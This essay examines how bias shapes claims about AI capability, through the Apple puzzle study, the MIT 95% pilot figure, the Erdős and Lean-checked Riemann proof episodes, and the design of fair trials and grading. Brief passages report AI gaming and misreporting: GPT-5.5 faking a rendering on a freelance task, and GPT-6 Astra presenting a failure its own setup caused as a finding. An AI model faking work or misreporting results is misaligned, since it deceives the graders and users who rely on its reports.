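In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. They wanted tasks that they could make harder one step at a time, and that models were less likely to have memorised than published mathematics problems. They chose four puzzles:

- **Tower of Hanoi:** move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. There are three pegs.
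- **Checker Jumping:** make a row of red checkers and a row of blue ones change places by sliding and jumping.
- **River Crossing:** take pairs of actors and agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- **Blocks World:** rearrange stacks of lettered blocks into a given order.

The models had to list every move without using tools such as a programming environment. A simulator checked the list, and one illegal move made the whole answer wrong. Each model made 25 attempts at each size of puzzle. Most could write up to 64,000 tokens, which are pieces of text often shorter than a word.

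On the easiest puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on harder ones, but beyond a certain size both kinds scored close to zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, almost always solved Hanoi with five disks but hardly ever with eight. The models also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles approached the size at which they failed, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm for Hanoi or Checker Jumping did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current methods "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning", but many people who shared the paper left out the "may".

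### How much the length limit explains

Critics soon objected that the models had run out of room. To move the largest disk in Hanoi, a player must first move all the smaller ones out of the way and afterwards move them all back on top. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so *N* disks need at least 2^*N* − 1 moves. A pseudonymous programmer who repeated the test, quoted in the essay *Give Me a Reason(ing) Model*, counted about ten tokens a move:

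| Disks | Moves | Tokens for one full list | Full lists that fit in 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 25 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 6 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 1 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 0 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 0 |

No model could have listed the solution for 13 or more disks within that limit, so failures at those sizes don't measure reasoning. Readers could have checked this with simple arithmetic before sharing the paper. The limit may also have affected results at 12 disks, because the instructions asked models to write out the complete list of moves for every solution they explored. Shojaee and colleagues later removed all sizes above 12.

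The limit does not explain the failures at eight disks, because a model could have written the list of moves 25 times within it. According to Shojaee and colleagues, the first wrong move at that size typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255.

Small errors explain more. Suppose a model gets each move right 99% of the time, whatever the size of the puzzle:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of no mistake |
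|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% |

On a chart this looks like a collapse, although the model is just as accurate on every move. The drop is steep because each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves on which it can make a mistake.

Shojaee and colleagues reply that the models still failed when they removed the randomness from how the models pick each token. DeepSeek-R1 then never solved the eight-disk puzzle, which it had previously solved 18% of the time. But a model that makes no random choices can still choose a wrong move. Their stronger reply is that the models also failed short puzzles. River Crossing with three pairs takes only 11 moves, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually went wrong by the fourth.

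The programmer who repeated the Hanoi test also saw why models wrote less on harder versions. Above about seven disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped working through each move and instead described the algorithm, then wrote out an answer. At around nine to eleven disks, models began to write that they would not list so many steps. Lawrence Chan of the evaluation group METR considers this good judgement, according to the AI news site The Decoder. That is fair when a model declines to write 32,767 moves, but at eight disks the full list was short and the models still got it wrong.

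### River crossings with no solution

Some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible. As Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) explain in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, a solution exists if the boat holds at least four people. A smaller boat holding *k* people can take at most 2*k* − 1 pairs across, so a boat for three can take five pairs but not six. Apple's team tested six or more pairs with a boat for three and counted every answer as a failure, so a model that correctly said there was no solution would have scored zero.

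A short program could have checked this almost instantly. Six pairs make twelve people, and the boat and each person can be on either of two banks, so there are 2^13, or 8,192, arrangements to search.

Shojaee and colleagues later dropped these cases, explaining that the puzzle's "dynamics shift considerably" with six or more pairs. They did not say that the cases had been impossible to solve. They were right that their result for three pairs still held, since that version can be solved with a boat that holds two. One reader of *Give Me a Reason(ing) Model* solved it by hand in a little over ten minutes, while Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in a couple of attempts each.

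### A joke that passed for a rebuttal

The most popular reply to Apple's paper, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), began as a joke. Alex Lawsen wrote it with Claude Opus, which did most of the writing. The first version assumed that models had to repeat the whole list of moves at every step. The number of tokens would then grow with the square of the number of moves, and models would reach their token limit at about seven disks. They had failed near that point, so the reply seemed to explain the failures.

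Readers pointed out that models do not write their answers that way. In a corrected version, Lawsen moved the limit to 12 or 13 disks and conceded that the models had failed "well before these theoretical limits". He still blamed length constraints, but now argued that the models had chosen to stop early.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves Hanoi with 15 disks, and in a small number of trials they nearly always succeeded. This shows that they could write the procedure as code, but Apple had tested whether they could carry it out move by move, which is a different ability. Although the joke contained mistakes, its criticism of the impossible river crossings was valid.

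Many people took Lawsen's satirical reply to Apple's paper seriously. *Claude's rebuttal to Apple's recent paper went viral* (Kellogg, 2025) quotes his explanation that he had meant the satire to be obvious, but a researcher told him that they regularly reviewed conference submissions of about the same quality, so it looked like a normal paper. Gary Marcus, who had defended Apple's paper, complained in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper* that people were still sharing the reply as real after Lawsen had admitted it was satire.

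Researchers also kept using the joke. In October 2025, *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* repeated the claim about the square of the number of moves, which Lawsen had already corrected. In November, a machine learning club in Austin discussed the joke as work by Anthropic researchers. Shin (2025) published the club's notes in a post also called *The Illusion of Thinking*, and corrected them six days later, after a colleague at Anthropic explained the mistake. In March 2026, *LEAD*, by Pushkin and Abbé, whose affiliations are EPFL (a Swiss university) and Apple, cited the joke as evidence that models can write a program for the puzzle. It gave the language as Python, but Lawsen had asked for Lua. The point is probably still correct, since Chan also found that models could write such a program.

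### Who believed the Apple paper

Ruben Hassid posted that Apple had "just proved" that reasoning models "don't actually reason at all", and the post received 12 million views, according to *Give Me a Reason(ing) Model*. In *A knockout blow for LLMs?*, Marcus called Apple's paper "pretty devastating" to large language models. The Association for Computing Machinery, a leading society of computer scientists, republished his post on its blog. The Wall Street Journal covered the paper, and the Guardian printed an opinion piece about it by Marcus.

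In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison thought the Apple paper got far more attention than it deserved because its title attracted people who already considered language models over-hyped. That is plausible, but he offered no evidence about their motives and said he had only skimmed the paper.

Marcus had argued since 1998 that neural networks break down on material unlike their training data, so he had an honest reason to trust the paper more than most readers did. He also told his readers that many people fail at the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, which weakens the paper's argument. He answered that AGI should combine human adaptability with a computer's reliability. That is a reasonable goal, but people who fail at eight disks can still reason, so failing the test does not show that a model can't reason.

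Some people's verdicts differed from their general view of AI. One reader of *Give Me a Reason(ing) Model*, who claimed to be famously pessimistic about language models, found the paper "completely unconvincing" as a reason for pessimism. The two sides also usefully checked each other's claims. Critics of Apple found the impossible crossings, and critics of the rebuttal found the false assumption about tokens.

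### The replication and newer models

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, making ten attempts at each setting. To rule out the length limit as the cause of failure in Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time and started each request from where the last had ended. The model still failed consistently with about eight or more disks. Two copies of it taking turns did worse, often making legal moves back and forth without reaching the goal.

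In River Crossing, the model solved versions with up to 100 pairs once the researchers used only solvable puzzles. Enthusiasts could easily overstate this result, because solving the larger versions mostly means repeating the same steps. With a boat for four, one pair can take the others across one pair at a time. The model had most trouble with five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences work. Difficulty therefore depended more on how few solutions there were than on how long they were. The replication tested only one model, made by Google, and Google's charitable arm helped fund the study. The researchers state that the funder had no role in the work.

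Later AI systems did much better on these puzzles, mainly because researchers organised the work differently. In November 2025, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* described a system that split the Tower of Hanoi among many small calls to language models and solved the 20-disk version, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Pro succeed on Blocks World tasks.

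Splitting up the work does not remove every difficulty. Pushkin and Abbé gave models the best strategy for Checker Jumping and asked for one move at a time. A given model still got a few steps wrong more than half the time, and taking a vote among repeated answers did not help because the same wrong answer kept winning. Different models got stuck at different steps, which suggests that the puzzle itself does not set a limit common to all models. When Pushkin and Abbé had OpenAI's o4-mini look several moves ahead at difficult points, it solved versions with 13 checkers on each side, which take 195 moves. The models Apple tested had failed with four on each side, which takes 24 moves.

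Tools also make a large difference. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) gave models a logic problem in which each step depends on all the earlier ones. Without tools, even leading models became much less accurate as the number of steps grew. When models could write and run code, even small ones did not show this drop. Shojaee and colleagues had ruled out tools because they wanted to see what a model could do alone. That was sensible, but it makes their result weak evidence about products that can run code.

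The newest models can still fail without such help. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles and report that accuracy often fell by more than 50% once a puzzle passed a certain size. They infer that the models rely on brittle shortcuts, arguing that genuine reasoning would get worse gradually. But the same paper gives the formula behind the 99% example above, in which a constant chance of error produces a sudden drop. The evidence supports a narrower claim than Apple's, that language models working alone are unreliable at long procedures that allow no mistakes, and that how long a procedure they can manage depends on the model and the task.

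### The 95% figure

The claim about failing pilots came from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report by MIT NANDA, a project at the MIT Media Lab. The researchers reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences. None of these was a random sample of companies. The report describes its figures as only "directionally accurate" because they are based on interviews instead of official company reports.

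To count as a success, a specialised AI system had to get beyond the pilot stage and have a measurable effect, which the authors looked for about six months after the pilot. A tool that saved every employee an hour a week would not qualify if nobody had measured the gain. The report gives these shares for AI systems that a company had built or bought for a particular purpose:

| Stage | Share of all organisations |
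|---|---|
| Evaluated such a system | 60% |
| Ran a pilot | 20% |
| Put it into production | 5% |

The 5% is a share of all organisations, including the 40% that had never evaluated a specialised system. By the report's own numbers, about 75% of the organisations that piloted one had not put it into production. If the 5% came from the 52 organisations interviewed, it represents two or three of them. Even with a random sample of that size, the true share could be from about 1% to 16%.

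General chatbots did much better. Nearly 40% of organisations had deployed one, and employees at more than 90% of the companies surveyed regularly used personal AI tools for work.

The report's own summary encouraged the misreading. It stated that 95% of organisations were getting "zero return" and that only 5% of pilots were producing millions in value. By that second standard, a pilot that saved half a million dollars would not count. On 18 August, Fortune ran the headline *MIT report: 95% of generative AI pilots at companies are failing*. Readers who saw only the headline could not know that "failing" meant having no measured financial return. The magazine also described 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees, which does not match the report.

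On 19 August the Nasdaq share index fell by about 1.4%, Nvidia by 3.5% and the software company Palantir by more than 9%. Many news stories named the report as one cause. Sam Altman had also said a few days earlier that investors were overexcited about AI, and investors were waiting for a speech by the head of the US central bank, so nobody can say how much of the fall the report caused. Ten weeks later Nvidia became the first company worth $5 trillion, but neither the fall nor the recovery is good evidence about pilots.

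Sceptics repeated the number, but so did consultants and software firms, who used it to sell their own ways of making AI projects work. There was a similar interest behind the report itself, since NANDA was developing technology for the kind of AI agents the report recommended. The report blamed most failures on tools that did not remember feedback or adapt to a company's routines, and it listed NANDA's technology among the systems that the next stage of AI would depend on.

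The report could be read in less than an hour. Critics pointed out its small sample and loose definitions within days, but they had no striking number of their own to offer, and people kept repeating the "95%" figure. The flaws do not show that most pilots succeed. In a 2025 survey by S&P Global Market Intelligence, 42% of companies had abandoned most of their AI initiatives, up from 17% the year before. Neither figure measures what AI can do, since a company may drop a capable system because its staff won't use it, its data are disorganized or the subscription costs too much.

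### Ten Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, left hundreds of unsolved problems. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, keeps a website that lists them and records which have been solved. He marks a problem as open if he does not know of a solution, so some "open" problems have answers in papers he has not seen.

In October 2025, the OpenAI researcher Mark Sellke wrote that he and a colleague had used thousands of queries to GPT-5 to find solutions to ten problems "listed as open" on the site. Kevin Weil, then an OpenAI vice-president, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems that had been open for decades, and had made progress on eleven more. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the ten problems.

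The claim lost its qualification as it passed directly from one person to another at the same company. Only days before, Sellke's colleague Sébastien Bubeck had correctly described an earlier case, praising GPT-5 for finding a solution that was already twenty years old. Weil could have avoided the mistake by asking Sellke or Bloom, or by opening one of the papers. He may have wanted a breakthrough, but he may also have misread "listed as open" and trusted a capable colleague.

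This correction spread quickly. Weil deleted his post, and TechCrunch reported the affair within days in *OpenAI's 'embarrassing' math* (2025). The quoted word came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, also mocked OpenAI. Both men were right about the mistake, though they worked for OpenAI's competitors and had a reason to enjoy it.

GPT-5's original achievement was useful, though less exciting. Old results can be hard to find because mathematicians give the same idea different names or publish it in obscure places. GPT-5 found ten solutions that the keeper of the list had missed, which is good evidence that it could search the mathematical literature.

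Weil's mistake removed one piece of evidence that AI could solve open problems, but it provided no evidence that AI couldn't. In June, Marcus had quoted with approval a software engineer's remark that language models are "decent solvers of already solved problems". The affair seemed to confirm this, but finding a published solution does not show that a model was unable to produce a new one.

New solutions soon followed. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 and Aristotle, a theorem-proving system made by Harmonic, solved Erdős problem 728 with little human help. The mathematician Terence Tao said that, as far as he and others knew, nobody had published a solution before.

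On 6 October 2026, almost a year after Weil's post, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, containing solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. According to the Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, about 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check. People who had taken the 2025 blunder as proof of a lasting limit were therefore also wrong.

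The numbers from 2026 are also easy to inflate. The 722 manuscripts do not represent 722 solved problems, and the 372 include problems on which the model made only partial progress. Even counting those, OpenAI reported results on about 9% of the problems it had tried. The company withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*). Those three were 0.4% of the total, though someone determined to see a repeat of 2025 could point to them.

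## Tests and study designs that keep attitudes out of capability results

In most tests of AI, someone has to choose the tasks, decide how much help the system gets and judge whether its work is good enough. Hope or dislike can influence each of these decisions. Researchers can limit this influence by leaving some of the decisions to chance, to a machine or to people who don't know whose work they are judging. A proof checker, for example, gives the same answer for the same file whether the person running it admires AI or hates it.

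### Computer-checked proof

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value. Alpöge posted a four-page note but no conventional paper (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel examines each step and rejects the proof if any step breaks the rules of logic.

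Experts normally check a new proof by reading it, and they may read more generously or more suspiciously depending on who wrote it. Lean's kernel removes this bias, but it cannot check whether the theorem in the code is the intended one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c*, *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* never equals *c*^*n* when *n* is 3 or more. In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this version is false and cannot be proved. But a different mistake might produce a true statement that is much easier to prove than the intended one.

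*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes four checks made within a day of Alpöge's announcement. The statement of the hypothesis came from Mathlib, Lean's shared library, where specialists had already vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two separate programs confirmed that the theorem it proved was exactly Mathlib's, and several proof checkers accepted an exported copy of the proof. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that all 175,187 files also passed his own checks and that the proof assumes only Lean's three standard axioms.

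Using several checkers matters because AI has become very good at finding bugs in them. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) links to two reports from August 2026 on flaws in Lean's own kernel, and a sceptic could fairly wonder whether Claude had exploited such a flaw. Breitner writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has never seen an AI agent try this unless asked to. He also supervised Claude in building con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, provided that standard set theory is consistent. Other people independently wrote several of the other checkers, in different programming languages, and these all accepted Claude's proof, so the evidence for it does not rest only on a checker that Claude also wrote.

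Lean has checked the whole argument, so the proof is correct, but that doesn't mean people understand it. Rubinstein has been writing a guide for human readers with the help of three AI systems. The 22 November draft was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove.

Lean also doesn't record who had which idea. Hours before OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem in September 2026, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster posted about his own progress with Alpöge, which built on a programme by two other mathematicians, and about his dealings with OpenAI. Both projects used Lean, but Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) did not yet give a clear account of what had happened. "AI proved it" could mean that a system worked from a single instruction or that a specialist steered it throughout, and these are different capability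 claims. Judging between them requires the prompts, the failed attempts and an account of what the people contributed.

A claim that a result was "checked in Lean" also needs to be checked. OpenAI released 290 results with Lean code in October, and according to Xena, the code for about 38 of them did not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more than that. For some theorems, the statement itself is hard to check. The theorem statement in Axiom Math's computer-checked classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and in November Xena knew of nobody who claimed to have checked all of the difficult ones.

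### Timing the work instead of asking about it

Programmers can be badly wrong about whether AI helped them write code faster, as Joel Becker and colleagues at METR showed in a randomised trial published in July 2025. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks from those projects, each expected to take about two hours, and the researchers randomly chose the tasks on which AI was allowed. For those tasks, developers mostly used Cursor, an AI code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers recorded their screens and noted how long every task took.

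| Source of the estimate | Effect of AI on completion time |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% shorter |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 38% shorter |
| Developers' forecast | 24% shorter |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% shorter |
| Measured times | 19% longer |

By these figures, a task that took 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it, while the developers believed it had taken 80. Because AI use was assigned at random, an enthusiast couldn't use it only on the easiest tasks, or a doubter only when already stuck. The result also didn't depend on anyone's general impression of the tool, because the study compared times task by task.

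Developers in the trial knew when they were using AI, so an enthusiast may have tried harder on those tasks. The 95% confidence interval for the increase in completion time was also wide, from 2% to 39%. The trial covered only experienced developers working on code they knew very well with the tools of early 2025, so people who cite it as proof that AI slows programmers down are ignoring nearly all of its conditions.

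METR started a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and reported on it in February 2026. The ten developers who had returned from the first trial were now an estimated 18% faster with AI (confidence interval from 38% faster to 9% slower), and the new recruits were an estimated 4% faster (from 15% faster to 9% slower). Both intervals include the possibility of no effect.

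The tools had improved, but the sample had also changed, which made the results hard to interpret. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. Some developers ran several AI agents at once, so it was unclear how much time to count for each task.

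Holding back tasks can hide most of a real benefit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length. AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six, so it saves 20% overall. If the developer withholds three of the four tasks that AI speeds up, AI helps with only one of the remaining seven, and the measured saving falls to 7%. METR thought its estimates were probably too low for this reason, and that developers were likely gaining more from AI in early 2026 than a year before. It called the data weak evidence for the size of the increase and began to redesign the experiment.

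People who object to AI could distort a trial in the opposite direction by withholding the tasks it would do worst on, because they fear having to use it. Researchers can reduce both problems by having someone else choose the tasks and by counting all participants in the group they were randomly assigned to, even those who ignore the instructions.

### Blind grading against people

Timing works when people agree on what counts as finished. But an essay or a design needs a judge, and some judges mark down work because they believe AI made it, as the labelling experiments described earlier showed. Blind grading is meant to prevent this by not telling judges whether a person or an AI system produced the work.

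Peter Scarfe and colleagues at the University of Reading came close to the ideal in a 2024 study. They submitted answers written by GPT-4 to online psychology exams under the names of 33 invented students. The markers did not know about the experiment and raised no concerns about 94% of the AI submissions. On average, the AI submissions earned grades about half a classification higher than those of real students, but they did worse in the final-year module. The study tested a 2023 model on exams that students took at home, so it shows little about research or supervised work.

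Researchers can rarely deceive graders so completely. Graders who know that some of the work comes from AI will look for its style and may well recognise it, as most participants did in the Chinese study of student writing. Putting all the work into the same layout helps a little. Researchers can also ask graders to guess the source and check whether the marks correlate with the guesses. A correlation is hard to interpret, though, because graders may guess that a human wrote a piece simply because they think it is good.

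Randomising the labels gives a clearer answer. Suppose that graders mark essays by people and by an AI system, and that half of each kind carry the wrong author:

| | Labelled as human | Labelled as AI |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | 70 | 64 |
| Written by AI | 73 | 67 |

In this example, the AI essays score 3 points higher than the human essays under either label, and the AI label lowers any essay's score by 6 points. Researchers who used only truthful labels would have compared 70 for the human essays with 67 for the AI essays and concluded that people write better. The same design would also have revealed a bias in favour of AI. It works less well when the style makes the source so obvious that graders ignore the label.

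Graders also need to see what people achieve under the same conditions. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work and decide whether it is at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 reached that level on 15.8% of projects, compared with 2.5% for the best agent when the benchmark was released.

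AI's score of 15.8% on this index is well below what a professional would get, but the gap is smaller than it looks because a second professional would not score 100% either. If two professionals are equally skilled and evaluators can always tell which result is better, the second will match or beat the first only half the time. Ties would raise that figure. To measure the human score, researchers would have to commission each project twice and grade the second version exactly as they grade the AI's.

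Equal conditions are hard to arrange. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* describes a setup with more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours of computing time per project, and a second AI agent that criticised the work as a demanding client would. A person would probably do better too with a colleague's criticism before handing in the work. Careful grading also takes time. In one project, GPT-5.5 faked a rendering, which a grader could detect only by inspecting the geometry of the 3D model. A hurried grader might have missed this even if the grading was blind.

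### Epoch's test of its own work

Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, tested whether leading models could do its employees' jobs. In *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Mantell and Stewart describe the October round, in which six models each attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning research. Each model had its own workspace, about as much background information as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task, with no human help.

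Graders then scored the work against a list of requirements that Epoch sets for its staff. In October the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, point out that this is still a failure, since Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece if an employee had submitted it. Nor does the score mean that AI could do 65% of the job, because the models may have met the easier requirements and missed the hard ones. They did best at well-defined work such as coding, and worse when they had to exercise judgement.

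Epoch tested newer models in November, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. The two scored about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, so a buyer relying on the index would have expected them to do this work about equally well.

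An index can hide such differences because it averages scores across different skills. Lee gives an earlier example in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall, but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. Benchmarks also favour tasks that a computer can grade, and Epoch's own work includes many tasks that a computer can't grade.

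The size of the 17-point gap may be imprecise because it comes from 11 tasks with one attempt at each. Scoring 0 instead of 100 on one task would lower a model's average by 9 points, so two unlucky attempts could produce a gap of about this size. Repeating each task several times would show how much of the gap was luck.

Epoch's employees also have a personal interest in whether AI can do their jobs. Some may hope it can't, while others might enjoy reporting that it can. A written list of requirements limits how much this affects the marks, and outside graders who did not know which work came from AI would limit it further. The choice of tasks also affects the results. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. That makes sense for a test of what AI still can't do, but if Epoch keeps removing tasks that models have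 mastered, its average score will understate their progress.

### Fresh questions and rules fixed in advance

Models learn from public text, which may include published tests, so a high score may reflect memorised answers. Sceptics often use this possibility to dismiss a success, and enthusiasts seldom ask about it. Both sides can check by testing the model on private or newly written questions.

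Epoch tested AI models on the video game Slay the Spire. According to Mantell and Stewart, GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its games at the basic difficulty and 17% at the hardest. The game is nearly a decade old and models know a great deal about it, so Epoch also tested them on the sequel, which came out in 2026. Astra won 35% of games at the sequel's hardest setting, but that setting is easier than the original's, so the two figures are hard to compare directly. The best human players win about 85% of games in the original and 95% in the sequel. Astra won a fifth as often as they did in the original and over a third as often in the sequel, so memory does not seem to explain its results.

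When test questions are private, outsiders cannot check them for mistakes or for a slant towards one side. Epoch reviews other groups' benchmarks, and by the October round-up it had judged one sound and three flawed, and had too little information to judge four more. Testers can publish a few sample questions at the start and release the rest once they have written replacements.

A reported score should also include the exact model version, its settings and the date. In November 2026 a reader replied to Hong and colleagues that the best agent on the Remote Labor Index automated 2.5% of projects, although Fable 5 had already reached 15.8%. The same model's score can also change. Lee reported scores on Epoch's index of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1, and Mantell and Stewart later reported 169 and 166. Someone who took Astra's score from Lee and Fable's from Mantell and Stewart would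 report a tie, though Astra led in both sources.

Testers also need to decide beforehand what will count as success. Suppose a model completes a task in 30% of attempts, and two people watch the same five attempts. There is an 83% chance that it succeeds at least once, which would let an enthusiast truthfully report that it can do the task, and a 99.8% chance that it fails at least once, which would let a sceptic truthfully report that it can't do it reliably. If they had agreed to publish the success rate over the five attempts, they would both have reported the same number.

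Fixing the rules in advance stops people from moving the pass mark after they see the result, but they can still choose a bad test or pass mark. An enthusiast can choose a test that nearly any program would pass, and a sceptic can demand a perfect score that no employee would reach. Testing a few competent people first will expose both problems.

### When a failure means that a system cannot do something

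Failing a task is different from being unable to do it. In the October round of Epoch's test, Hong and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra run a small experiment on other models. Astra gave them too few tokens, and 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then reported this as an important finding about what the models could do. Apple's puzzle study had the same problem at its largest puzzle sizes.

Before anyone says a system cannot do a task, they need to check that the task has a solution and that the grader would recognise it. They can then raise the length limit, reword the instructions, provide the tools a person would have and try again with the newest version. If a competent person fails under the same conditions, the test may be at fault. It also helps to include an easy task of the same kind that the system is known to manage. If the system fails that too, the setup is probably wrong.

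The number of attempts matters as well. If every attempt fails, the true success rate may still be above zero:

| Independent attempts, all failed | Highest success rate compatible with this, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

A single failed attempt, such as the screenshots people share online, shows almost nothing about a system's success rate. A system that has failed 25 times in a row might still have a success rate of one in nine. Even 300 failures with one set of instructions would be little evidence of how the system performs with another.

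Between the 2.5% and 15.8% results on the Remote Labor Index, both the models and the software around them improved, so nobody can tell from these results alone how much of the early failure was due to the models. Running the original agents' models with the new software would help separate the two effects.

A sceptic may fairly complain that this makes a limitation claim impossible to establish, because an enthusiast can always ask for one more attempt with a better prompt. Narrower claims avoid this problem. Evidence can support the claim that "this model solved none of 100 such problems with these tools and two hours of computing time", which is also more useful to an employer than an argument about what the model might do with perfect instructions. Enthusiasts should also limit their claims to the conditions tested. If a model succeeds only after an expert has rewritten the prompt twenty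 times, that success is not evidence that an ordinary user can rely on it.

### Giving many analysts the same data

Researchers who accept the same data can still analyse it in different ways. Suppose that in 100 runs a model gives 50 right answers and 28 wrong ones, and the other 22 runs stop at the length limit. The score is 50% if the unfinished runs count as failures and 64% if they are left out. An analyst could defend either choice, and might unknowingly prefer the one that gives the more welcome result.

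In a 2026 paper, George Borjas and Nate Breznau measured this kind of influence in research on immigration. They used an earlier experiment in which 158 researchers in 71 teams stated their views on immigration policy, then analysed the same data to test whether immigration affects public support for social welfare programmes. The teams produced 1,253 statistical models, with results ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive. Teams that favoured immigration tended to find more positive effects on support than teams that opposed it. Much of the difference came from how the teams designed their analyses. Other participants gave lower marks to the methods of teams with strong views in either direction.

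The finding is not decisive, because the researchers' opinions were not randomly assigned and few of the teams opposed immigration. Breznau and the original organisers had also reported in 2022 that researchers' prior beliefs explained little of the wide variation in results. Both findings can be true, since ideology may shift the average result while most of the variation comes from other choices. Knowing a researcher's politics is therefore not enough to predict their result.

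Few, if any, researchers have run such a study about AI. It could use records from a trial like METR's to answer one exact question, such as how much access to AI changed the time needed for a task. The organisers would recruit similar numbers of enthusiasts, sceptics and people worried about AI's dangers. Before seeing the data, each analyst would state the result they expected and, separately, the result they wanted. They would then decide, for example, whether to count abandoned tasks and how to treat time when an agent worked in the background. Other experts would grade their methods without seeing the results.

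The organisers should also give analysts some artificial data with a known answer, so that the organisers can measure error as well as disagreement. Yang's invented medical records had a known answer, but an agent could make the exposure's real effect seem smaller or disappear by adjusting for things that happened after the exposure. When Yang made the question more precise and pointed out this problem, the exposure's name had less effect on the agents' conclusions, though it still made some difference.

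A study could also give human analysts the same records, telling half that they were about an AI assistant and half that they were about "software tool X". If sceptics and enthusiasts disagreed only when they were told the tool was AI, their views of AI would be the likely cause. The disagreement could still reflect honest reasoning from different priors. To test whether hopes played a part, the organisers would compare analysts who had expected the same result but hoped for different ones.

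## Procedures for people who disagree about AI

Two people can accept the same test result and still disagree about what AI will do to jobs or to humanity's chances of survival. Several procedures help them find where their views diverge and what would change their minds. Honest people with different priors can disagree for years, so a procedure can be useful without producing agreement.

### Finding the premise in dispute

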